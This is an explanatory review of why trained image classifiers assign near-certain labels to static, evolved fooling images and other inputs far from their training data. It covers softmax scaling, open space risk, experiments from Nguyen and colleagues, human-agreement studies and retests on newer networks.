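# Why trained classifiers give confident labels to noise and other inputs far from their training data

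## What classifier confidence is, and what counts as far from the training data

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, adjusting the function until it gives the correct label the highest score for most of them. Image classifiers trained this way do well on new photographs similar to the ones they were trained on. But they often label television static, or a pattern that no person would recognize, as a familiar object with a probability close to 100%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) drew attention to this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with fooling images, which are meaningless pictures that a search procedure adjusted until a network gave them near-certain labels.

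Confident labels on unfamiliar inputs are a practical worry because a car or a diagnostic system might use the probability to decide when to fall back on another sensor or call a doctor. They also raise a theoretical question about what the network has learned. A network trained on a thousand photographs of lions may have learned something like a region around lions, or only which side of a boundary between lions and the other classes they fall on. Ordinary test accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, because the test photographs of lions lie in the same part of the input space as the training ones.

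### From scores to probabilities

The raw score for a class is its logit. A classifier with K classes computes K logits, f₁ to f_K, and then converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}$$

The results are positive and sum to one. The largest of them is the classifier's confidence.

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top class gets a probability of about 0.67. Multiplying every logit by ten raises that probability to about 0.99995. The order of the classes and the proportions between the logits stay the same, so the increase comes from scale alone. Dividing the original logits by ten lowers the probability to 0.37, barely more than an even three-way split. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and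 Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many overconfident predictions to this use of the exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the output.

Softmax also discards the absolute level of the logits and keeps only their differences, so logits of −98, −99 and −100 give the same top probability, 0.67, as logits of 2, 1 and 0. The output therefore doesn't show whether every class scored very low. There is no "none of the above" option unless someone adds one as an extra class. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a ten-class network's confidence can't fall below 0.1, its value when every class gets the same probability.

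Training usually minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy, which is the average, over the N training examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

If the first class is correct in the example above, that example contributes 0.41 to the average loss at the original scale and 0.00005 at ten times the scale. So a classifier that already ranks its training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its logits. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which somewhat limits this growth.

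The cross-entropy loss is a sum over the training examples, so two functions that agree on all of those examples have the same loss, whatever they output elsewhere. The output elsewhere is not random, because the same weights apply to every input and the form of the function determines how it extrapolates from the data. But nobody chose that behaviour, and the loss contains no term that would correct it.

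### Open space and conservative boundaries

Suppose a two-dimensional training set has two equally large round clusters of points, a red one centred on (2, 0) and a blue one centred on (−2, 0), both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier computes the logit 2x for red and −2x for blue, where x is the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary is the vertical line halfway between the clusters.

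At the centre of the red cluster, the confidence in red is about 0.9997, which seems reasonable. It is the same a thousand units straight up, where no example has fallen, because neither logit depends on height. At (10, 0), well to the right of any red example one could expect to collect, confidence is higher than at the cluster's centre. The classifier assigns a colour to every point of the plane, with near certainty outside a narrow strip along the line.

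Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, raised this problem for support vector machines, classifiers that place their boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the known classes. In their illustration, the classifier is trained on dogs, frogs and birds, and it separates the dogs with a plane. It then labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, including a raccoon. A wide gap is sensible between the clusters of training data, but it has no bearing on the unlimited space beyond them.

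They call that territory open space, "the space far from known data", and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there. To measure how much of it a classifier claims anyway, they define open space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognizes the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and S_O is a large ball that contains the positively labelled open space and the positive training examples. The ratio is therefore the share of the positively labelled volume that lies far from any data.

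If points within 2 units of the red cluster's centre count as near, and the large ball has a radius of 100 around the origin, the near region makes up 0.08% of the area labelled red in the ball, and the open space risk is 0.9992. In more dimensions, the near region's share is even smaller. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. If a flat boundary there just touches the near region, a ball with only twice that region's radius gives a risk within 10⁻²³⁵ of 1. Nguyen and colleagues similarly proposed that, in high dimensions, the region a network assigns to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy.

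These figures depend on the cutoff for "near" and the size of the ball, and Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as only one theoretical possibility. Minimizing open space risk alone is also not enough, since a classifier that recognized only its stored examples would have no open space risk but would be useless. They therefore define open set recognition (recognition where unknown classes can turn up after training) as minimizing the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their method based on this definition adds a second plane behind the known class and labels only points between the two planes. In the toy case, this would exclude points far to the right, but the point a thousand units up would still be labeled red.

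A slab does not provide what writers on AI safety call a conservative concept boundary. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this as a simple boundary that classifies as few things as possible as positive. Taylor et al. (2016), in a discussion of open research problems, add that the simplest concept that fits the examples lets in too many odd cases, while a perfectly minimal concept admits only the training examples and can never recognize a new one. A conservative boundary therefore covers the known positive examples, new ones like them, and little else. In the toy case, it would be a closed curve around the red cluster.

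A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether it was just describing a classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid them, so the description is uninformative unless it specifies how. The training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, and a penalty on false positives can act only on the negative examples someone thought to include. That seems right, and cross-entropy has the same limitation because it acts only on the training examples.

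### Which class, and how likely the input is

The red and blue classifier's probabilities are exactly correct if the point came from one of the two clusters. Under that assumption, a point a thousand units above the red cluster has a 0.9997 chance of being red. The mistake is applying the assumption to a point so far away. The red cluster's density there is a decimal with more than 217,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit, and the blue cluster's density is smaller still. The classifier's probability depends on how the two densities compare, not on how small they both are.

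Discriminative and generative models differ in whether they estimate how likely an input is. A discriminative model, such as a softmax classifier, estimates only p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of the input itself, and may model labels as well. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis for their results was that discriminative training leaves networks open to being fooled, and that a generative model might resist this by discounting any label when p(x) is low. They could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to large photographic datasets.

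Using an estimate of p(x) to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that autoregressive models, which estimate the likelihood of an input piece by piece, can assign a higher likelihood to abnormal inputs than to normal ones. An estimate of p(x) helps only if it is good where there was no training data, which is also where the classifier has trouble.

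### Three meanings of "far"

Researchers use "far from the training data" for at least three situations, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Sometimes "far" means a large numerical distance, such as the distance an image moves when all its pixel values are multiplied by a thousand. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a theorem about "far" in this sense for ReLU networks, a common type of network built from piecewise-linear units. They also point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far apart two images can be. For example, two greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels can be at most 28 units apart in Euclidean distance.

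Static is far from the training data in another way, because it resembles no training image even though its pixel values are all valid and a camera could in principle record it. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) clipped their test noise to keep every pixel value in the valid range. Most fooling images are also far in this sense.

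In the third sense, an input is far from the training data if it depicts something outside the classifier's classes. A sharp photograph of a raccoon, given to a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds, may resemble the training images in fur, lighting and background but belong to none of the classes. Pixel distance is a poor measure of this. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values without changing the subject, and Salehi and colleagues note that two inputs can be close in pixels but far apart in the representation a network has learned. The choice of distance therefore partly determines which inputs count as unfamiliar.

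Out-of-distribution input is the usual term for input from a source other than the one that produced the training data. The term covers both static and pictures of raccoons, so using it can leave unclear which kind of input an experiment tested.

Many of the inputs in this literature are rubbish inputs, ones that a person would assign to none of the classes. Static is an example, and any confident label for it is a mistake. Rubbish inputs are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are real inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them, such as a picture of a lion that a network labels a library after an invisible change to the pixels. The altered picture still has a correct label, lion, and it lies very close to a correctly classified image. Hein and colleagues treat the two as related but different problems. They also test a hybrid, adversarial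 noise, which starts from a noise image and adjusts it within a small range to raise the classifier's confidence.

### How researchers measure the problem

The most direct measure is mean maximal confidence (MMC), the average confidence over a set of inputs. With ten classes, the ideal MMC on rubbish inputs is 0.1. MMC can mislead because it doesn't show how confidence varies across inputs. An MMC of 0.5 might mean that every input got 0.5, or that half got 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

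Other measures assess how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as a detection score and measured its performance by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar ones accepted as the acceptance threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value below 50% means that the unfamiliar inputs tend to get the higher confidence.

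The false positive rate at 95% true positives, as Liang and colleagues define it, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A lower rate is better.

A classifier can do badly on MMC and perfectly on AUROC and false positive rate. Suppose it gives every handwritten digit a confidence of 0.99 and every patch of static 0.95. Its MMC on static is 0.95, which is far too high, but its AUROC is 100% and its false positive rate is zero because a threshold of 0.97 separates the digits from the static. Its confidence on static would badly mislead anyone who treated it as a probability, but the classifier can still be used to detect static. All three metrics describe only the inputs the experimenter sampled, so a low average confidence on random static doesn't show how high confidence could get on inputs chosen to maximize it.

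## Evolved images that no person recognizes, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would get the highest possible confidence in each class from two trained classifiers, which were well known then but have long since been surpassed. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, such as something like a starfish when they searched for a high starfish score. Mostly they got static and abstract patterns, and the networks labelled many of these with more than 99% confidence.

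### The networks and three ways of making images

The smaller network, LeNet, reads handwritten digits. It was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and had an error rate of 0.94%. The larger one, AlexNet, dates from 2012 and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues used a copy whose top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

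Their search algorithm, MAP-Elites, imitates evolution to produce images for all the classes at once. For each class, it stores the image that has scored highest so far. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored one in any class where it scores higher, so an altered copy of one class's image can become the stored image for another. The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights.

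The images an evolutionary algorithm can find depend on how it represents them. The direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a 256 by 256 pixel colour image. The numbers start out random, and each has a 10% chance of changing at every step. That chance halves every 1,000 generations. Images made this way look like television static.

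The second encoding is indirect and uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution changes the formula, and because the same formula produces the whole picture, one change alters many pixels together. Feeding the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and feeding the vertical coordinate through a sine wave makes a pattern repeat down the page. CPPNs can also draw recognizable things. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had evolved pictures with the same encoding by choosing the ones they liked, and a network trained on ImageNet often gave these pictures labels related to the names their breeders had chosen. So if the search ended in unrecognizable patterns, the encoding alone doesn't explain why.

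Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which does use the weights. It starts from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, calculates how the probability of the chosen class k would change with each pixel, and moves all the pixels a small step η in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_k(x_t)$$

Repeating this step raised the confidence to 99.99% on images that were again mostly unrecognizable. When the researchers also shrank the pixel values slightly towards the average at every step, or blurred the image, more recognizable features appeared and confidence usually fell. With shrinking alone, confidence averaged 98.6%, and with the heaviest blurring, many classes never reached 99%. The effect therefore did not depend on evolution, and Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors soon objected that evolution had been unnecessary.

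### How confident the networks were

With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence in the evolved images was 99.99% by 200 generations. The direct runs had produced an image with that confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. None of the images looked like a handwritten digit, but some of the CPPN images shared features. Those that LeNet labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those that it labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

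Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet had overfitted MNIST, a small dataset, so they tested AlexNet to see whether training on 1.3 million photographs would prevent the problem. Static was much less effective at fooling AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the network's median confidence in the static images across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although in 45 classes the search found an image that scored at least 99%. For CPPN patterns, the median reached 88.11% in only 5,000 generations. On real test photographs, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those it labelled correctly. AlexNet was therefore about as confident in a typical evolved pattern as in a photograph it labelled correctly, so any confidence threshold high enough to exclude the patterns would also have rejected a large share of the photographs.

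The low median for static appears to reflect a 2014 search that stopped too early, rather than AlexNet's resistance to unstructured images. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the direct method on AlexNet and got a median of 25.89% with the original search length, about 8,000 trial images per class. With 50,000 per class, the median rose to 99.91%, and high-confidence static turned out to exist for nearly every class.

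The CPPN patterns often contain a feature of their class. The starfish image has orange shapes on the blue of water, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search for high-confidence images only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999. Many patterns also repeat these features. Deleting some of the copies lowered confidence for many images, usually slightly. The researchers inferred that the network had learned small and medium-sized features but little about how a whole object fits together, since adding endless buttons should make an image look less like a remote control.

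Even patterns scored low in one band of about 130 classes, the cats and dogs. The paper offers two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that AlexNet was trained on far more pictures of cats and dogs than of most other things, so it overfitted them less and was harder to fool. If so, larger datasets would help. The second is that softmax probabilities must add up to one, so an image can score high as a Japanese spaniel only if it scores low as every other breed. If a pattern gives ten breeds the same logit, none can get more than 10%. In that case, adding classes would also lower the scores, but perhaps without making the network harder to fool, since it could still put nearly all its probability on dogs. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog breeds for each pattern would help distinguish the two explanations.

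### Transfer, ensembles and a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the evolved images exploited accidents of one network by giving them to a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. Of the images evolved on one ImageNet network, 64.4% got the same top label from the second, compared with 0.1% expected by chance, and 6.1% got that label with at least 99% confidence from both networks. For two MNIST networks, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. When the labels matched, the network used in the search was nearly always more confident.

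Agreement fell when the architectures differed. AlexNet gave the expected label to 20.7% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate ImageNet network, and GoogLeNet gave the expected label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Much of the images' effect was therefore specific to the network they were evolved on, but both rates are far above chance, so some of the effect came from something the networks had in common.

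This suggests averaging several networks as a defence. The researchers built an ensemble of three different architectures and took the mean of their confidence scores. Averaging made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations evolution had still found images with a mean confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%. A mean of 90% requires each network to give at least 70%, so these images fooled all three.

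Another defence is to train the network on fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for them, filled it with CPPN images from their earlier runs, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and evolved images against that network. On MNIST they began with 6,000 fooling images, added 1,000 more each time, and continued until they had fifteen networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

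On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% when the extra class held 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class. Without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. The researchers suspected that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, and a further test supports this. They gave the retrained network 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had evidently learned to recognize the style of CPPN images, whether or not a person could see what they showed. This helps against an attacker who makes CPPN images, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the range of inputs that the network labels as, say, a lion, and the experiment used CPPN images for both training and attack. Later researchers tried training on noise and other outliers with the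 same aim.

### Why a search for confidence leaves the data behind

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that a discriminative model can assign a class a much larger region of input space than its real examples fill. An image deep inside that region can then get high confidence even if it is far from every real example of the class.

In the red and blue classifier from the previous section, for example, confidence in red rises steadily to the right, so a search that kept every change that raised it would move past the red cluster and keep going. Fooling images would result from the same process in 196,608 dimensions. An adversarial example, by contrast, only has to cross a boundary close to a real photograph.

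Every possible image gets some top label, so the 1,000 regions together fill the whole space of images, and photographs take up very little of it. That part of the hypothesis is hardly in doubt, but the claim about confidence needs evidence. The experiments show that high-confidence images exist far from the photographs, and in great variety, since separate runs of evolution produced different-looking images for the same class. They don't show how much of the space such images fill, because a search can find rare points. The direct runs on AlexNet started from random static and needed thousands of generations to make much progress, which suggests that high confidence was not typical of random pixels, at least for that network.

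The fragments of stitching and the partial agreement between networks suggest that the evolved images may contain real traces of the class. If the evolved baseball really has the stitching of a baseball, it shares that feature with photographs of baseballs, though it is far from them in pixels and in overall appearance. It may then be incomplete to say that the classifier is only extending a class into regions where it has no examples. One way to find out is to ask people what they see in the images.

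### Whether people can guess the labels

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported eight online experiments, most with about 200 participants. They told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. The first experiment used 48 of the CPPN patterns from 2014, each shown with AlexNet's label and a label from another of the patterns. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and tended to reject it for only three of the 48 images.

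An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so this result could reflect little more than colour. The second experiment therefore offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as bagel and pretzel, and 91% of participants still picked the first choice more often than chance. The third offered all 48 labels at once. Participants guessed the machine's answer in one version and answered "What is this?" in another, and in both about nine in ten did better than chance. In the fourth, participants saw eight images of static, a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and had to pick the static that matched. They correctly matched each of the eight images more often than chance. The remaining experiments used adversarial examples, such as altered digits and objects, with broadly similar results.

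Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like a thing and being that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier can only choose a label from its list, and a person made to choose from a list does something similar. Zhou and Firestone don't claim that people spontaneously see a bagel in such an image.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that these figures say little about how much people and networks agree. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. The scoring counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this method about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. The reply recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a participant chose the network's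 label:

| Task | Participants above chance, by Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, by Dujmović and colleagues | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pattern: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
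| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Both columns are correct. Agreement of 10% is nearly five times what guessing gives, so the patterns carry some information about their labels. But it is too low to show that people recognized the images in general, and none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labeled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

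To see what people were relying on, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered participants four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, participants agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, AlexNet labels one image, a fluorescent orange curve, a volcano, and the wrong labels were lighter, missile and table lamp. People could see that the label should fit something orange and curved, but they had no way to choose among the four. The researchers picked the wrong labels by eye, so the 28.5% figure reflects deliberately tempting alternatives. However, AlexNet chose from all 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, with confidence above 99%.

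The choice of image mattered as much. For each of ten classes, a separate group picked out the evolved images that looked most and least like the class. Participants did far better than chance on the images that looked most like the class and worse than chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident in both. In another experiment, participants' agreement with the network was about 26% on ImageNet fooling images, where guessing gives 10%, and close to 10% on MNIST ones. When participants had to say which of three images of static made by a gradient method contained a given object, such as a robin, they did not do significantly better than chance on any image.

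Dujmović and colleagues tested whether images that fool many networks come closer to what people see, using 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were tempting, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. Two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, whereas a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. Dujmović had removed any image that depicted its class, which lowers the agreement between people and networks somewhat. The experiment still counts against the idea that people use whatever the networks share.

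The comparison with clouds explains why a network gives a label to a pattern, but it is less good at explaining the near certainty. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's choices might also yield high confidence if they were treated as votes and put through softmax, which can turn a modest lead into near certainty, as the previous section showed. For 75% of the eight images of static, people's most popular choice was the machine's label, so softmax could produce high confidence in that label. But in the experiments with 48 labels, people's most popular choice differed from AlexNet's for at least 75% of the images, so softmax would mostly have produced confidence in some other label.

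### Confident labels from a few real pixels

All these images are synthetic. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found something similar inside ordinary photographs. They looked for the smallest set S of an image's pixels that was enough for a confident label after they had blanked out all the others:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here f_c is the probability of the class the network predicted for the whole image, x_S is the image with only the pixels in S left, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. To find S, they removed pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the probability least. They use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network assigns a high probability to a class based on pixels that mean nothing to a person.

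On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, classifiers needed on average fewer than 5% of an image's pixels, about 50 dots scattered on a blank background, to reach 99% confidence. When the researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in each test image, the network ResNet20 labelled 92.48% of the reduced images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full images, and was slightly more confident on the reduced ones. Four people shown a sample of 100 reduced images got 19.2% right, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers think colour helped them, since blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

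Accuracy depends heavily on which pixels are kept. When the 5% were chosen at random, the same network's accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the procedure looks for one that keeps confidence high. It therefore closely resembles the search for fooling images, except that it can only delete pixels. The reduced images also transferred poorly between networks. One ResNet18 labelled them with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8%.

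Carter and colleagues nonetheless argue that the remnants contain real regularities of the dataset. They trained new networks on only the 5% remnants, and these networks labelled the remnants of unseen test images almost as accurately as ordinary networks label whole photographs. This held even when a network of a different type had chosen the pixels. However, the first network's predicted label guided the choice of pixels, so the new networks may have learned to infer the label from the pixels' positions. The weak transfer to networks trained on whole images is also consistent with this explanation. Training on random 5% subsets gives clearer evidence of real signal, because no label guides the choice of pixels. Those networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing.

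On ImageNet, the researchers examined Inception v3, a network that misclassifies 22.55% of photographs. On average, 9.1% of an image was enough for 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. The pixels for a pizza traced the plate and the table, those for a giant panda included bamboo, and those for a traffic light were sky. Relying on the background doesn't hurt test accuracy, because test photographs of pandas also contain bamboo. Ordinary testing therefore doesn't reveal the problem, which would appear only with pictures from other sources.

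Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed, because the remaining pixels had to be enough for all of them. Blanking out a random 20% of the pixels in training and testing also increased the number. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but raised it by 6 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. A network trained to withstand adversarial examples still overinterpreted.

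It is hard to say whether such features are mistakes. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a feature people can't perceive may be a real property of the world that supports good predictions. It may also be an artifact, like a lens flare in a photograph, which can be useful for prediction but comes from the instrument. He thinks machine learning has no theory yet for telling the two apart. The distinction matters less for a network that gives near-certain labels to static, because a feature that reliably indicates robins in photographs is not evidence of a robin when the image isn't a photograph.

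### Retests on newer classifiers

AlexNet, LeNet and Inception v3 are now outdated, and Nguyen and colleagues could only predict that better networks would behave the same way. Gupta and colleagues tested this prediction by rerunning both evolutionary methods on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, and each column heading gives the number of trial images per class.

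| Network | Patterns, 2,000 | Patterns, 50,000 | Static, 8,000 | Static, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet. But the transformer, the newest of the three, was the easiest to fool with static, reaching 95% with the same budget that got AlexNet to 26%. Better accuracy on photographs evidently doesn't come with lower confidence on static.

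The same researchers then used their own method, SPOOF, to show that such images take little searching to find. SPOOF starts with a black image and repeatedly changes one colour value of one random pixel, keeping the change if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, and the images were still almost entirely black, with 1.25% and 3.62% of their pixels changed, respectively. ResNet-50's mean confidence was only 79.5%, so confidence stayed much lower for a minority of classes.

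Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining with an extra class for fooling images. For AlexNet and CPPN patterns, median confidence fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had seen it fall to 11.7% in 2014. Of the nine combinations of network and attack, only static against ResNet-50 showed a large drop, from 79.5% to 2.6%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such retraining offers no meaningful resilience. That conclusion is too strong, because they retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas the 2014 experiment trained a whole new network. The most likely explanation for the gap is that a network has to learn new features to pick out CPPN images, which it can't do when only its last layer is retrained.

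Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the fewest pixels that preserve the top label, using 1,000 images and 15 ImageNet classifiers, including more recent models. Inception models needed about 24% of the image and ResNets about 14%. The larger ConvNeXt and EVA models, which were also among the most accurate, needed only 5% to 8%. Kelly and colleagues wonder whether this is a sign of overfitting. But they required only that the label stay on top, at whatever confidence, so their figures don't show that the newer models are confident on so few pixels. They also found larger pixel sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, while Carter and colleagues found smaller ones. This difference may come from the confidence threshold.

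In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered real images by at least a set amount while keeping the network's label correct. CIFAR-10 photographs became coloured noise, but ResNet-18 still gave them their original labels with a confidence of about 1.0. A second network, trained separately, recognized 48.5% of the most heavily altered images but only about 15% when random noise of the same size replaced the alteration, so the altered images had kept information that other networks can use. Much less transferred between networks on ImageNet photographs, where VGG-16 kept the label for about 10% of the images made with ResNet-152. These are also older networks, and the evidence about people is thin because only five took part in the test of whether they could still recognize the images.

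## Random noise and the linear explanation, 2014

Engineers who built digit readers for the post office had to deal with meaningless inputs long before 2014. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a system for US mail that rejected a small share of its inputs as unclassifiable. According to *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Vasconcelos (1995), Linden and Kindermann pointed out in 1989 that a standard network could label random patterns as confidently as the best real examples of a class. Their remedy was to add random patterns to the training data and teach the network to reject them. Bromley and Denker used the same method in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993). The network can be given an extra output for a rubbish class, or trained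 to keep all its ordinary outputs low on such patterns.

Vasconcelos looked for the cause by training networks on clusters of points in a plane and plotting their outputs across the rest of it. The networks rejected only points in the gaps between clusters and confidently labelled almost everything beyond the clusters, out to the edges of the plot. As in the red and blue example, training had put boundaries between the classes but not around them. He also ran gradient descent on the input of a trained digit classifier, much as Nguyen and colleagues did two decades later, and produced deformed shapes that the network accepted as digits.

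These shapes, like the evolved images of 2014, came from a search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported that classifiers of digits and small photographs gave confident labels to random noise, without any search. They also offered an explanation.

### How often noise gets a label

The researchers generated 10,000 noise images to test classifiers trained on MNIST. Each image had 784 pixel values, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They counted it as an error when a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

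| Classifier | Noise images with a digit above 0.5 | Average confidence on those images |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, so the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. Softmax regression has no hidden units, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The averages in the last column leave out the noise images that got no confident label, so they are not MMC values. The confidence on those images must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so the MMC was about 0.91 to 0.92 for the maxout network with softmax and between 0.46 and 0.62 for softmax regression.

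The sigmoid network helps show how much of the problem comes from softmax. A sigmoid turns each class's score into a probability separately, so all ten can be close to zero, which amounts to answering "none of these". The error rate fell by 30 percentage points, to 68%. Having ten outputs makes an error more likely, because only one has to exceed 0.5. If the outputs were independent, each would have to exceed 0.5 on only about 11% of the noise images to produce a 68% error rate.

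Softmax regression had a lower error rate than the deep networks, but it still gave confident labels to most of the noise. The problem can therefore occur without depth, although Nguyen and colleagues had concentrated on deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10. The network made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

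### Which labels noise gets

The errors were spread very unevenly across the classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were labeled 5 and none were labeled 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labeled frog, and the network never chose airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. The paper doesn't explain this. One plausible reason is that a maxout unit takes the largest of several sums, which is usually positive on noise, so different noise images produce similar activity in the hidden layers and get the same few labels.

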